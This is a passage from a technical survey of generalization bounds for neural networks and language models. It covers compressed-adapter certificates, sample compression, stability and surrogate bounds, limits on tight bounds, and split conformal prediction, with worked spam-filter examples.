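2. They train a student with a far smaller adapter, called TinyLoRA. It has 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all, and fixed random matrices spread them over the parameters. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token. Reinforcement learning gives feedback only on whole answers.

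3. They round the 3,984 numbers to five shared levels and compress the result. The file contains the five levels, the level of each number and four bits that record which of ten rounding schemes they chose.

The second stage matters a great deal. Training TinyLoRA by reinforcement learning without a teacher gave bounds that were 15% lower on average. An ordinary rank-1 LoRA adapter gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding.

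They applied the method to four kinds of task. The mathematics problems range from high school to the International Mathematical Olympiad. The programming tasks come with tests the code must pass. The general-knowledge questions include medicine, law and logic. In the text-to-SQL tasks, the model turns a question into a database query and may try out queries for up to five turns. To save computing time, they measured accuracy on 4,096 random prompts from each collection, which adds 2.2 points to the penalty. The last column of the table comes from putting the published file sizes into the formula.

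| Task | Prompts | Size of the change | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The text-to-SQL change is the largest file but has the smallest penalty, because it has more than five times as many prompts. The files for programming and general knowledge are short because more than 80% of their numbers were rounded to the same level, close to zero.

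These penalties match the published gap of 6 to 11 points between the students' measured accuracies and their lower certified accuracies. The certified accuracies are still 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, so the students' improvement extends to new prompts from the same source. The largest gain was in text-to-SQL, where the base model got only about 5% right. An answer there counts only if it is inside a prescribed pair of tags, so part of that gain may come from learning the format rather than from writing better queries.

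The certificates cover the rounded students under the sampling settings used in the evaluation, but not the teachers. The students reach only 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy. The certificates also require the base model to be independent of the prompts. The base model, Qwen3.5, appeared in February 2026, after many of the public collections that supplied the prompts. If its developers trained it on some of those collections, it does not meet this requirement.

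A held-out test would have given a stronger guarantee more simply. Each training run used at most 12,800 prompts (200 steps of 64). Even if the team tried three learning rates for both teacher and student and never reused a prompt, more than 80% of every collection remained unused. Testing the teacher on 4,096 of those unused prompts would give a margin of 1.9 points, with no compression and no loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues use such a bound, which has no term for file size, when they test students on tasks from another domain. Their main result is therefore most useful for showing that a few thousand bits can hold most of what this kind of training adds to a model. It would be more useful as a guarantee if prompts were too scarce to set any aside.

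### Rebuilding a predictor from a few examples

Some learning algorithms produce a predictor that depends on only a few of the training examples. A support vector machine's boundary, for instance, depends only on the examples nearest to it or on the wrong side of it, and would be the same without the others. Anyone with the data can then rebuild the predictor from a list of which examples to use. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth used this observation to derive an error bound in the 1980s, and researchers call the approach sample compression.

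Suppose the predictor depends on k of the n examples. If someone had named those k positions before seeing the data, the other n − k examples would be an ordinary held-out set. In fact the algorithm chose the positions after seeing everything, so the proof applies a union bound over all the ways to choose k positions out of n, and over all values of k. Bazinet and colleagues use a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every such subset at once:

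R(h) ≤ R̂₋(h) + √((ln(n choose k) + 2 ln(k + 1) + ln(π²/6) + ln(2√(n − k)/δ))/2(n − k)).

R̂₋(h) is the error rate on the n − k examples that the predictor does not depend on. For a filter rebuilt from 100 of 10,000 e-mails, the four terms are 556.8, 9.2, 0.5 and 8.3. Dividing their sum, 574.8, by 19,800 and taking the square root gives a margin of about 17 percentage points. If the filter misclassifies 2% of the other 9,900 e-mails, its certificate is 19%, or 10.7% with inversion.

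The first term connects the bound to description length. Identifying which 100 e-mails were chosen out of 10,000 takes 803 bits, or about 8 bits per e-mail, although each e-mail may be thousands of bits long. The content of the e-mails adds no bits because the bound does not count the errors on them.

Few popular algorithms depend on such a small subset of the examples. If a support vector machine used 3,000 of the 10,000 e-mails, the margin in the bound would be 66 percentage points. Langford applied a similar bound to support vector machines on eight data sets and found that it did not work well. He also proved that the bound can't be made much tighter in general, so the way to improve a certificate is to find a predictor that needs fewer examples.

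Neural networks normally depend on every training example. Pick-To-Learn, an algorithm by Dario Paccagnan and colleagues, makes them compressible by changing how they are trained. It starts with an initial network, fixed without using the sample, and an empty training set, then proceeds iteratively.

1. Apply the current network to all the examples outside the training set and find the one on which it does worst.

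2. If even that example meets a preset standard, such as a correct label, stop.

3. Otherwise, add the example to the training set, retrain the network on that set and return to the first step.

The examples in the final training set are enough to rebuild the network. If Pick-To-Learn is run on those examples alone, it picks the same worst example at each step, because the original choice is still there and no remaining example is worse. The sequence of networks is then identical, provided that training and tie-breaking are deterministic.

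If the algorithm stops after choosing 100 of the 10,000 e-mails and the final network labels all the others correctly, inversion gives an error bound of 5.6%. Bazinet and colleagues call the method very effective at producing tight bounds for deep networks. But it requires many rounds of training, and mislabelled examples are a problem because the network often does worst on them. Each one that enters the training set adds about 8 bits to the description.

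The bound applies to the network that Pick-To-Learn returns, without added noise or rounding. A network trained in the ordinary way on all 10,000 e-mails might be more accurate, but this bound does not apply to it. Bazinet and colleagues point out that coresets, small subsets of the data chosen to reduce the computation needed for training, could also serve as the k examples in the bound, but they know of no one who has tried this.

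## Norms, stability and surrogates: which bounds are tight for neural networks

Most of the network certificates so far cover networks altered to suit the bound, by adding noise to the weights, rounding them or training the network in an unusual way. To bound the error of a network trained in the ordinary way, without altering it, researchers have tried using the size of its weights, the stability of the training algorithm, and the amount of information the network retains about its training sample.

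### Weight norms and margins

A classifier's margin on an example is the score it gives the correct label minus the highest score it gives any other label. Doubling every weight of a linear classifier doubles all its margins without changing any answer, so a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights, which a norm measures. Take a two-class linear classifier whose score is positive for one class and negative for the other, so that its margin is simply the score, counted as positive when the answer is right. Fix a limit B on the length of the weight vector, a limit X on the length of the inputs and a margin γ before seeing the data. A textbook bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every such classifier:

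R(h) ≤ R̂_γ(h) + 2BX/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

R̂_γ(h) is the share of training examples with a margin below γ. If the weight vector and the images all have length 1, the margin is the cosine that Langford used in his PAC-Bayes bound for linear classifiers. With 10,000 images and γ = 0.2, the two terms added to R̂_γ(h) are 10 and 1.2 percentage points. If 2% of the training images have a cosine below 0.2, the upper bound on the error rate is 13.2%, regardless of the number of pixels in each image.

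In a deep network, each layer can magnify the output of the one before, so the norm in the bound is in effect a product over layers. If each of 18 layers contributed a factor of ten, the product would be 10¹⁸. Training increases it further, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the scores grow and so pushes the weights up. Bazinet and colleagues evaluated a 2023 bound of this kind by Tomer Galanti and colleagues, which can be computed from the network's weights, architecture and training images alone. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR10, the bound on the error rate was 3.8 × 10²¹ percent. Several other norm-based bounds contain constants that nobody has calculated.

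### Replacing one training example

An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the losses of the predictor it returns. Uniform stability is the largest possible change,

ε = max |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)|,

over all samples S, all samples S′ that differ from S in one example, and all new examples z.

Stability limits the generalization gap through a symmetry. Suppose the owner of the spam filter draws one extra e-mail, swaps it for the first training e-mail and trains again. The two e-mails come from the same source, so on average the second filter's loss on the extra e-mail, which it trained on, equals the first filter's loss on the e-mail it trained on. The first filter has never seen the extra e-mail, and its loss there differs from the second filter's by at most ε. A loss on new mail therefore exceeds a loss on training mail by at most ε on average. The same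 argument works for every position in the sample, so

E[R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over samples.

An average is not a guarantee for the sample in hand. An average gap of one point is compatible with a gap of 20 points on one sample in twenty and no gap on the others. To get a high-probability bound, note that replacing one example changes the gap by at most 2ε + 1/n when the loss lies between 0 and 1. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to more general functions of independent examples, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

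R(A(S)) ≤ R̂(A(S)) + ε + (2nε + 1)√(ln(1/δ)/2n).

For 10,000 e-mails and ε = 1/n, the average gap is at most 0.01 percentage points and the 95% allowance is 3.7 points. For ε = 1/√n, the average gap is at most one point, but the allowance is 247 points. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced bounds of this kind in 2002. Theorems from 2020 reduce the part that depends on ε to the order of ε ln n.

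To use a stability bound, the user has to know ε, which is a maximum over all possible samples, not just the one drawn. Formulas bound ε in some simple cases. For example, stochastic gradient descent on a smooth convex loss has ε ≤ (2L²/n) × (the sum of the step sizes), where L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. Deep networks do not satisfy these conditions. With the zero-one loss, if replacing one training example changes even one prediction, some loss jumps from 0 to 1 and ε is 1, so stability bounds normally use a smoother loss.

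### Computing the stability of a training run

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute a stability value by program instead of deriving it from assumptions about the loss. They use Abstract Gradient Training, which replaces each weight with an interval during training. At every step, the program widens each interval enough to contain any value its weight could take if up to k training examples were replaced. Passing a test example through the trained network gives a range for its loss, and the width of that range bounds how much those replacements can change the loss.

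This describes samples close to the observed one, while the average gap depends on all samples. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker bridge the difference with a discount. Let ε(S*) be the stability at one particular sample S*, and let B be the largest value of ε(S*)·e^(−βk) over all possible samples, where k is the number of examples in which S* differs from the observed sample. With probability at least 1 − δ over the observed sample,

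E[R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))] ≤ B · exp(β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8).

With the default β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for every n. The discount is mild, since with 10,000 examples, a sample that differs in 100 of them still counts at 37% of its value. At this sample size, the bound is vacuous if the intervals cover the full range of the loss at 135 or fewer replacements, so the program has to keep them narrow for far more than one replacement.

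The left-hand side is still an average over samples. With 95% probability, the computed number is at least as large as this average, but the particular network being evaluated may have a larger gap. An appendix sketches a looser bound on the gap for the observed sample.

The experiments cover toy data, small networks on MNIST, and final classification layers trained on top of fixed image and language models, including Gemma-4-E2B. The computed bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than earlier bounds with valid proofs. One published shortcut, which estimates stability numerically, consistently gave values below the true gap on the toy data, so a small value from an unproved approximation cannot replace a proven bound. The intervals widen with each layer and with longer training, and the bounds were visibly looser for deeper networks.

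### Information about the sample

The mutual information I between the sample and the learned predictor measures, in nats, how much the predictor reveals about the sample. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a sample of size n, the average gap is at most √(I/(2n)). I is zero if the algorithm ignores its data. If the algorithm picks from a list of a million filters, I is at most ln(10⁶), or 13.8 nats, so the average gap on 10,000 e-mails is at most 2.6 percentage points.

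In general, the mutual information I depends on how the output varies over all the samples the source could produce, so the user cannot calculate it from one sample. For a deterministic algorithm with real-valued weights, it can be infinite. Conditional mutual information is always finite. Coin flips determine which half of 2n examples is used for training, and the conditional mutual information measures how much the predictor reveals about the flips, which is at most n ln 2 nats. Bazinet and colleagues point out that the resulting bounds either hold only on average or limit the error rate on the unused half instead of the risk. Checking the unused half requires its labels, and with those the user can count the mistakes directly.

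### Bounding a network through a simpler one

Bazinet and colleagues do not measure the network's capacity at all. Let f be the network that the owner wants to certify and h a simpler surrogate with a good certificate of its own. Whenever f is wrong and h is right, the two disagree, so

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr(f(x) ≠ h(x)).

Counting disagreements requires no labels, and on m fresh inputs that played no part in choosing f or h, the exact binomial bound applies to the count. Suppose C(h) is the surrogate's certificate at confidence 1 − δ, and the two predictors disagree on k of the m inputs. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

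R(f) ≤ C(h) + Bin(k, m, δ),

where Bin(k, m, δ) is the exact binomial bound on the disagreement rate. If a simple spam filter has a certificate of 4% and disagrees with the owner's network on 100 of 5,000 unlabelled e-mails, the second term is 2.4%. The network's risk is then at most 6.4%, with 90% confidence. The network can have any size and design, and it can train on all the labelled data.

The inequality is loose when f is much better than h, because it counts every disagreement as a possible mistake by f, even when only h is wrong. The disagreement rate is at least R(h) − R(f), so the bound can't fall below 2R(h) − R(f). If the surrogate h errs 15% of the time and the network f errs 6% of the time, the bound can't fall below 24%, however much unlabelled data is available. Improving the network while keeping the same surrogate raises this floor.

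Bazinet and colleagues compare their bound with the other frameworks on four criteria. In the table, "any network" means that the framework covers an unmodified network without assumptions about its design or training.

| Framework | Computable | Non-vacuous | Any network | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes | yes | yes | no | none |
| Sample compression | yes | yes | no | none |
| Model compression | yes | yes | no | none |
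| VC dimension | no | no | yes | none |
| Information-theoretic | yes | yes | no | labelled |
| Norm-based | yes | no | yes | none |
| Partition-based | yes | no | yes | none |
| Surrogate, zero-one or Lipschitz loss | yes | yes | yes | unlabelled |
| Surrogate, other losses | yes | yes | yes | labelled |

A Lipschitz loss changes at a limited rate as the network's output probabilities change. Cross-entropy is Lipschitz only with a constant so large that the bound becomes vacuous, so it falls in the last row. The table omits the ordinary held-out test, which would have the same entries as the last row and is much simpler to carry out.

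### Where the tight certificates come from

For the main experiments, Bazinet and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR10. They kept 10% of the training images for validation and a fifth of the rest for counting disagreements, which is about 10,800 images for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR10. All the bounds below have a confidence level of 99%. The last row, calculated from the published error rates, gives the exact binomial bound each network would get if the images in the disagreement set kept their labels and the network misclassified them at the same rate as the test images.

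| Bound on the unmodified network | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Partition-based | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Surrogate: best non-random coreset | 21.5% | 81.7% |
| Surrogate: Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Surrogate: model compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Surrogate: PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate: random coreset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Measured test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |
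| Held-out test of the network itself | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Khoat Than and Dat Phan's partition-based bound divides the input space into cells and depends on how the examples spread over them. It gives almost the same value for both data sets, although CIFAR10 is far harder, and neither value is much below the 90% error rate of guessing.

The best certificates come from the random coreset, a surrogate trained on a randomly chosen part of the labelled data. Because that part is chosen at random, the remaining labelled images are an ordinary held-out set for the surrogate, and the bound has no capacity term. Bazinet and colleagues had expected this surrogate to do best because it "enjoys a test set bound".

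The next-best CIFAR10 results also depend largely on held-out data. Those surrogates were pretrained on 50% to 70% of the training images and certified on the rest. The compressed change to the pretrained network took about 30 bytes, and the PAC-Bayes divergence was 1.6 nats, so the certified surrogates were nearly the same as the pretrained networks. Only the bounds for Pick-To-Learn and the non-random coresets include a penalty for choosing examples after seeing the data, and both exceed 50% on CIFAR10. Pick-To-Learn's 3.9% on MNIST is the only strong result in the table that depends little on held-out data.

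Labelled images would have helped far more than a better surrogate. If the owner of the CIFAR10 network set aside only 100 of them and the network misclassified six, the exact upper bound on its error rate at 99% confidence would be 13.9%, which is below the best surrogate certificate.

### When a training-set bound is worth having

Setting aside labelled examples leaves fewer for training. With tens of thousands of examples, losing a few hundred barely affects accuracy, and the held-out bound is tighter and easier to check. It is often tighter on small data sets too. The prompt experiments in the section on PAC-Bayes had 160 labelled comments, and the best training-set bound was between 37% and 47%, depending on the formula. If the team had searched for a prompt with 120 comments and that prompt had made five mistakes on the other 40, the exact bound at the same 90% confidence would have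 been 22%.

A training-set bound can be tighter than a test-set bound when labels are scarce and the predictor is very simple, as Langford found on some of his smaller data sets. It can also be used when the intended test set has already influenced the choice of predictor and nobody can collect another.

A second reason to want a bound is explanation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes validation as a measurement after the fact, which gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes. A good capacity bound would predict which changes to a design will help. This defence is fair for bounds whose value really depends on a property of the network or the algorithm, but a surrogate certificate that is mostly a held-out test explains no more than the test does.

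Companies often replace a tested model with a cheaper version whose weights are rounded to a few bits. The disagreement bound can limit the resulting change in risk using only unlabelled data. Bazinet and colleagues applied it to two language models, DistilBERT and GPT2, that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. For the best 4-bit versions, the bound on the change in risk was about 2 percentage points. If a held-out test had bounded the original model's risk at 5%, the 4-bit version's risk would be bounded at about 7%.

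### Ranking networks by their bounds

A bound too loose to be useful as a number might still show which of two networks will generalize better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings and checked whether over 40 measures ranked the networks in the same order as their generalization gaps. Sharpness measures, which reflect how little the weights can move before the training error rises, did comparatively well. Many norm-based measures did poorly, and some were negatively correlated with generalization, so networks with smaller bounds tended to have larger gaps.

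Later studies were less encouraging. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected that an average over many settings can hide cases where a measure fails completely. They proposed judging each measure by its worst setting, and none was reliable by that standard. In a 2025 position paper, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis argued that many measures are fragile, because small changes to the training procedure can alter them greatly while barely affecting the network. Nagarajan and Kolter's finding that norm-based bounds can grow with the sample size is another reason to doubt such measures. A measure of this kind may suggest an experiment, but it's a poor basis for choosing between two networks when a validation set is available.

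### No bound is tight everywhere

None of the more than a dozen published bounds in the 2020 study was tight throughout, and Gastpar and colleagues asked whether any bound could be. They call a bound uniformly tight if, for every learning algorithm and every distribution, it is close to the true risk with high probability.

Their first theorem concerns formulas that use only the training sample, the learned predictor and the class it came from. The 20,000 equally likely images from the no-free-lunch argument, where every labelling is possible, illustrate the idea. A sample of 10,000 draws contains about 39% of the images. A classifier that fits the whole sample may come from an algorithm that favours one particular labelling, which happens to be the right one, so its risk is 0. It may instead come from an algorithm that labels the unseen images at random, in which case its risk is about 30%.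 The sample and the classifier can be identical in both cases, so the formula gives the same number, which is wrong by at least 15 points in one of them.

The general result is for a class with a large VC dimension d and a sample of n ≤ d/2 examples. With probability close to one half, any such formula differs from the risk by at least about (d − n)/(4d), which is 12.5 percentage points at n = d/2. This happens either for the algorithms that favour the right labelling or across random combinations of labellings and algorithms that fit their training data, so the failure is not confined to one contrived distribution.

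Letting the formula depend on the algorithm that produced the predictor helps only partly. In the second theorem, an algorithm that learns one part of a rich class well cannot also have a risk that is easy to estimate on the whole class. One example uses rules that multiply each coordinate of the input by a hidden whole number, add the results and keep the remainder after division by 11. Any two different rules of this kind agree on exactly one input in eleven, so a learned rule has a risk of either 0 or 91%, and a coin flip between these values is right half the time. Gastpar and colleagues show that, for algorithms that fit the data and prefer a certain family of these rules, no formula can estimate the risk to within 45 percentage points with a probability above 60% for all the rules when there are fewer examples than coordinates.

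The theorems concern the tightness of existing bounds, not their validity. A bound may still be tight for a particular network and data set. For example, a compression bound can be tight on handwritten digits if it is loose on most other labellings, and fixing a code or prior in advance produces this trade-off. The theorems do not cover validation-set bounds, because they consider only formulas that use no extra data. Bounds that make assumptions about both the algorithm and the distribution can also be tight.

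Gastpar and colleagues add several caveats. They define a setting as overparameterized when no algorithm can learn all the distributions under consideration from n examples, whatever the number of weights, and real photographs with sensible labels may not fit that definition. They acknowledge a debate over which published bounds the first theorem covers. They also accept that someone could regard uniform tightness as unimportant, because it is easy to check whether a bound is tight for a given trained network. This objection seems right when the bound is used as a certificate for one network, since the certificate remains useful even if the same formula is vacuous for other people's data. The theorems matter more to anyone who offers a bound as a general explanation of why networks generalize, and Gastpar and colleagues ask such authors to state which distributions or algorithms they have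 in mind.

### Certificates without a parameter count

Three papers from 2026 present certificates that do not grow with the number of weights. *Escaping Parameter Space* and the paper on Dirichlet processes appeared in earlier sections, and *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) is the third. The last column of the table, again calculated from published figures, shows what a direct test on held-out data would give at 95% confidence.

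| Certificate | Held out | What the bound covers | Published bound | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Escaping Parameter Space*, ResNet-50 on CIFAR10 | 10,000 labelled images, from a second network only; 10,000 test images without labels | the network trained on all 50,000 images | 12.4% | 4.7% |
| *Escaping Parameter Space*, DINOv2 on ImageNet | about 10,000 labelled images | a nearest-neighbour classifier | 23.1% | the bound is one |
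| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, GPT-2 Small | 70,000 text sequences | the model with smoothed predictions | 14.8 bits | at most 7.7 bits |
| *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, convolutional networks on MNIST | nothing | a randomized network | 8.8% to 9.4% | 1.0% to 1.2% |

*Escaping Parameter Space* bounds a network's error using a nearest-neighbour classifier on the last hidden layer, which turns each image into a list of numbers. The classifier labels a new image by a vote among the training images with the most similar lists. The method splits the labelled data into five parts and trains five extra networks, each with one part left out. It then adds three rates: the nearest-neighbour error on the omitted part, the disagreement between that classifier and the extra network, and the disagreement between the extra network and the final one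 on unlabelled images. For ResNet-50 these were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and allowances for sampling error make up the rest of the 12.4% bound.

A certificate doesn't need the first two rates. The extra network never saw the omitted part, so its error rate there could replace both rates and can't exceed their sum. The nearest-neighbour step is useful for diagnosis instead. In one experiment, a training penalty pushed images of the same class apart in the hidden layers. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy and nearest-neighbour accuracy both collapsed. This is better evidence about why networks generalize than a correlation would be, although a penalty that strong may disrupt other things as well.

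Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their capacity term counts the ways to choose the features that occur in ordinary text. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound, but they defend their indirect derivation because it connects generalization to the model's internal structure.

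That connection looks weak in the paper's numbers. For GPT-2 Small, the pool contained 24,399 of the 24,576 features, more than 99% of the dictionary, so it was hardly sparse. The paper's formula for counting possible pools is also very loose for a pool this large. Naming the 177 missing features is enough to specify the pool, which reduces the capacity term from about 7.0 bits to 1.4, so most of the gap between the bound and the measured loss comes from the approximate count. The bound also applies to a smoothed model that spreads half of its probability evenly over the vocabulary.

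The paper on Dirichlet processes is the only one of the three that holds out no data, and its proof has a gap. It places the prior and posterior over possible data sources and correctly shows that the divergence between the resulting networks is at most the divergence between these two distributions. It then divides the input space into 256 cells and calculates only the divergence between the cell totals. Merging data into cells can only lower a divergence, so the result isn't an upper bound on the divergence the theorem requires. With the continuous prior used in the experiments, the full divergence is infinite, because the posterior puts weight on the exact training images and the prior almost surely does not.

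The random-label test shows the same problem. In the published results, the certificate is the training error plus 8.70 points for every model, from a linear classifier to a network with 4.2 million weights. The cells divide the images without regard to their labels, so shuffling the labels would leave the 8.70 points unchanged. A network that memorized the shuffled labels would have a certificate of about 9% but a true error rate of about 90%.

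## Bounds on individual predictions

A 2% bound on the spam filter's error applies only to its average over all messages, so the filter could still misfile every message in Welsh. Counting the mistakes in a held-out test can't detect this, because the count has the same distribution whether every e-mail has a 2% chance of being misfiled or the filter always fails on one kind of message that makes up 2% of the traffic and gets everything else right.

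*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a patient's age, family history and symptoms to predict that a drug will lower the patient's blood pressure by 10–15 mmHg. Such ranges could be right for 95% of patients on average and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

Two methods attach a bound to each prediction. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer, and the set is usually larger when the prediction is less certain. Kernel regression predicts a number and puts a band around it that widens as the input gets farther from the data.

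### The split conformal algorithm

Suppose a company sorts its e-mail into ten folders, and a trained model gives each folder a probability. For each e-mail, the company wants a set of folders that contains the right one with probability at least 90%. The probability that the set contains the right folder is called the coverage, and its target is written 1 − α, so α is 0.1 here. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of conformal prediction, which builds such sets.

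1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the answer y fits the input x badly. For the mail sorter, it can be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to folder y.

2. Collect n calibration examples that played no part in training, and compute the score of the correct answer for each.

3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

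4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at most q.

With 1,000 calibration e-mails, k is 900.9 rounded up, so q is the 901st smallest score. If q is 0.8, each set contains every folder with a probability of at least 20%. An e-mail with probabilities of 70% for "invoices", 25% for "orders" and 5% for "complaints" gets the first two folders. An e-mail with 97% for "invoices" gets only that folder.

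The proof of coverage needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 examples (the calibration examples and the new one) is equally probable. An i.i.d. sample has this property. The score function does not depend on the calibration examples or the new one, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. The new score is then equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is at most q exactly when it ranks among the k smallest of the n + 1 scores, and if there are no ties, the probability of this is

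k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

For the mail sorter, it is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. Ties can only raise the coverage.

The proof does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A bad model still gets 90% coverage, but its sets are too large to be useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, each set is a random selection of answers, large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time.

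### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The 90.01% is a probability over the calibration examples and the new e-mail together. But the company calibrates once and uses the same q for years. The true coverage of that q is a fixed number, which may be above or below 90%. The proof shows only that this number averages 90.01% over all the calibration sets the company could have drawn.

The company can also get a statement of the kind used for test-set bounds, with a failure probability δ for the calibration set. Let E be a candidate for the true miss rate, and consider the score that a fraction E of future scores exceed. The true miss rate is above E only if at most 99 of the 1,000 calibration scores exceed that value, because q is the 100th largest. The number that do has a binomial distribution, so

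Pr(miss rate > E) = Pr(at most 99 successes in 1,000 trials with success probability E).

The probability of at most 99 mistakes in 1,000 is 5% when the true error rate E is 11.6%, so with 95% probability the true coverage is at least 88.4%. This calculation is called binomial tail inversion.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves this result and notes that it closely resembles Langford's held-out bound. In a held-out test, the predictor is fixed and the number of mistakes is random, whereas in conformal prediction the user fixes the number of misses on the calibration set and the threshold is random. Vovk also gives a simpler version, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that guarantees only 86.1% coverage here.

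When the scores have no ties, the true coverage follows a known distribution, which is Beta(901, 100) in this example. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that when there are ties, this distribution is a lower bound on the coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates observe that the coverage is typically between 88% and 92% with 1,000 examples, which they consider enough for most purposes.

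With fewer examples, the average stays at about 90% but an individual calibration set can be much worse.

| Calibration examples | Rank of the threshold | Average coverage | Coverage reached with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | 90.0% | 71.7% |
| 20 | 19th | 90.5% | 78.4% |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 82.6% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 84.8% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,001st | 90.0% | 89.5% |

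With eight examples or fewer, k exceeds n, so there is no k-th score and every set must contain all the answers.

Small calibration sets are common in engineering. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that replace slow aircraft simulations. Engineers want an error range for each region of the aircraft, but costly data sets may contain few points from a given region. The paper proposes a guarantee for the coverage of the individual predictor in use, which approaches the standard guarantee as the calibration set grows.

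A user who wants at least 90% coverage with 95% probability can get it by choosing a higher threshold. With 1,000 examples, the 916th smallest score is high enough and raises the average coverage to 91.5%. With 50 examples, the user needs the second-largest score, and the average coverage rises to 96%. With fewer than 29 examples, even the largest score is too low to guarantee this.

### Sets that control other losses

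Conformal prediction controls one kind of loss, which is 1 if the correct answer is missing from the set and 0 otherwise. But in some tasks an answer can be partly right. For example, a program that marks a tumour on a scan may find most of the tumour's pixels and miss a few, so a natural loss is the share of the tumour it misses.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) extends the approach to such losses. The user indexes a nested family of sets by a parameter λ, so a larger λ gives a larger set and therefore a loss that is no higher. For the scans, λ determines how readily the program marks a pixel. The risk R(λ) is the expected loss at that setting. For each λ, the user computes an upper confidence bound on R(λ) from the calibration scans. The user then chooses the smallest λ for which this bound and the bounds for all larger λ are below the target α. With probability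 at least 1 − δ, the chosen setting has a risk of at most α.

Choosing among many settings on the same data usually requires a union bound, but the nesting makes it unnecessary here. Suppose the risk changes continuously with λ, and let λ* be the smallest setting with a risk of α. If the chosen setting has a risk above α, it is smaller than λ*, so the confidence bound at λ* was also below α. But the true risk at λ* is α, so that single bound was false, which happens with probability at most δ.

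With 1,000 calibration scans, a target of 10% and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the user needs a setting at which the program misses, on average, less than 6.1% of each tumour in the calibration scans. With the relative-entropy bound, that limit rises to about 7.8%.

### Why no method can cover every input

The guarantee for both kinds of set holds only on average over inputs, so they can still fail for a whole group, such as patients under 25.

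A stronger requirement is 1 − α coverage at every input x, for every distribution of the data. Vovk proves that a method can satisfy it only with very large sets, using an idea from Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. If the inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input ever repeats, the following holds at almost every input:

- When the answer is a number, the prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α.
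- When the answer is a label, each possible label is in the set with probability at least 1 − α.

For the ten folders and a target of 90%, the sets would have to contain at least nine folders on average.

To see why, take an e-mail x and any folder y. Imagine a second source of mail identical to the first, except that in a tiny region around x the correct folder is always y. If the region is small enough, a calibration sample from either source will almost certainly contain no e-mail from that region, so the method's output for x will have almost the same distribution for both sources. For the second source, the method must, with probability at least 90%, include y among the folders it predicts for x. It must therefore include y almost as often for the first source, and the difference disappears as the region shrinks. This holds for every folder y.

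A trivial method meets the requirement exactly by ignoring the input and returning all the answers with probability 90% and none with probability 10%.

The argument fails if an input has a positive probability of recurring, because the calibration set can then contain enough copies of it. It also fails if the user assumes that the right answer changes gradually with the input, because that assumption rules out the second source.

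### Partial remedies

One remedy is to choose groups in advance and calibrate each separately. Vovk gives the example of a method with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and for no women. Separate thresholds for men and women guarantee the target coverage for both. Groups can also be defined by the correct answer. For example, a spam filter can have a stricter limit on errors for legitimate mail, where a mistake usually does more harm.

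The drawback is that each group needs its own calibration examples. If the 1,000 e-mails fall into ten equal groups, the table gives coverage of at least 84.8% for any one group with 95% probability. For all ten groups at once, the union bound lowers this to about 81%.

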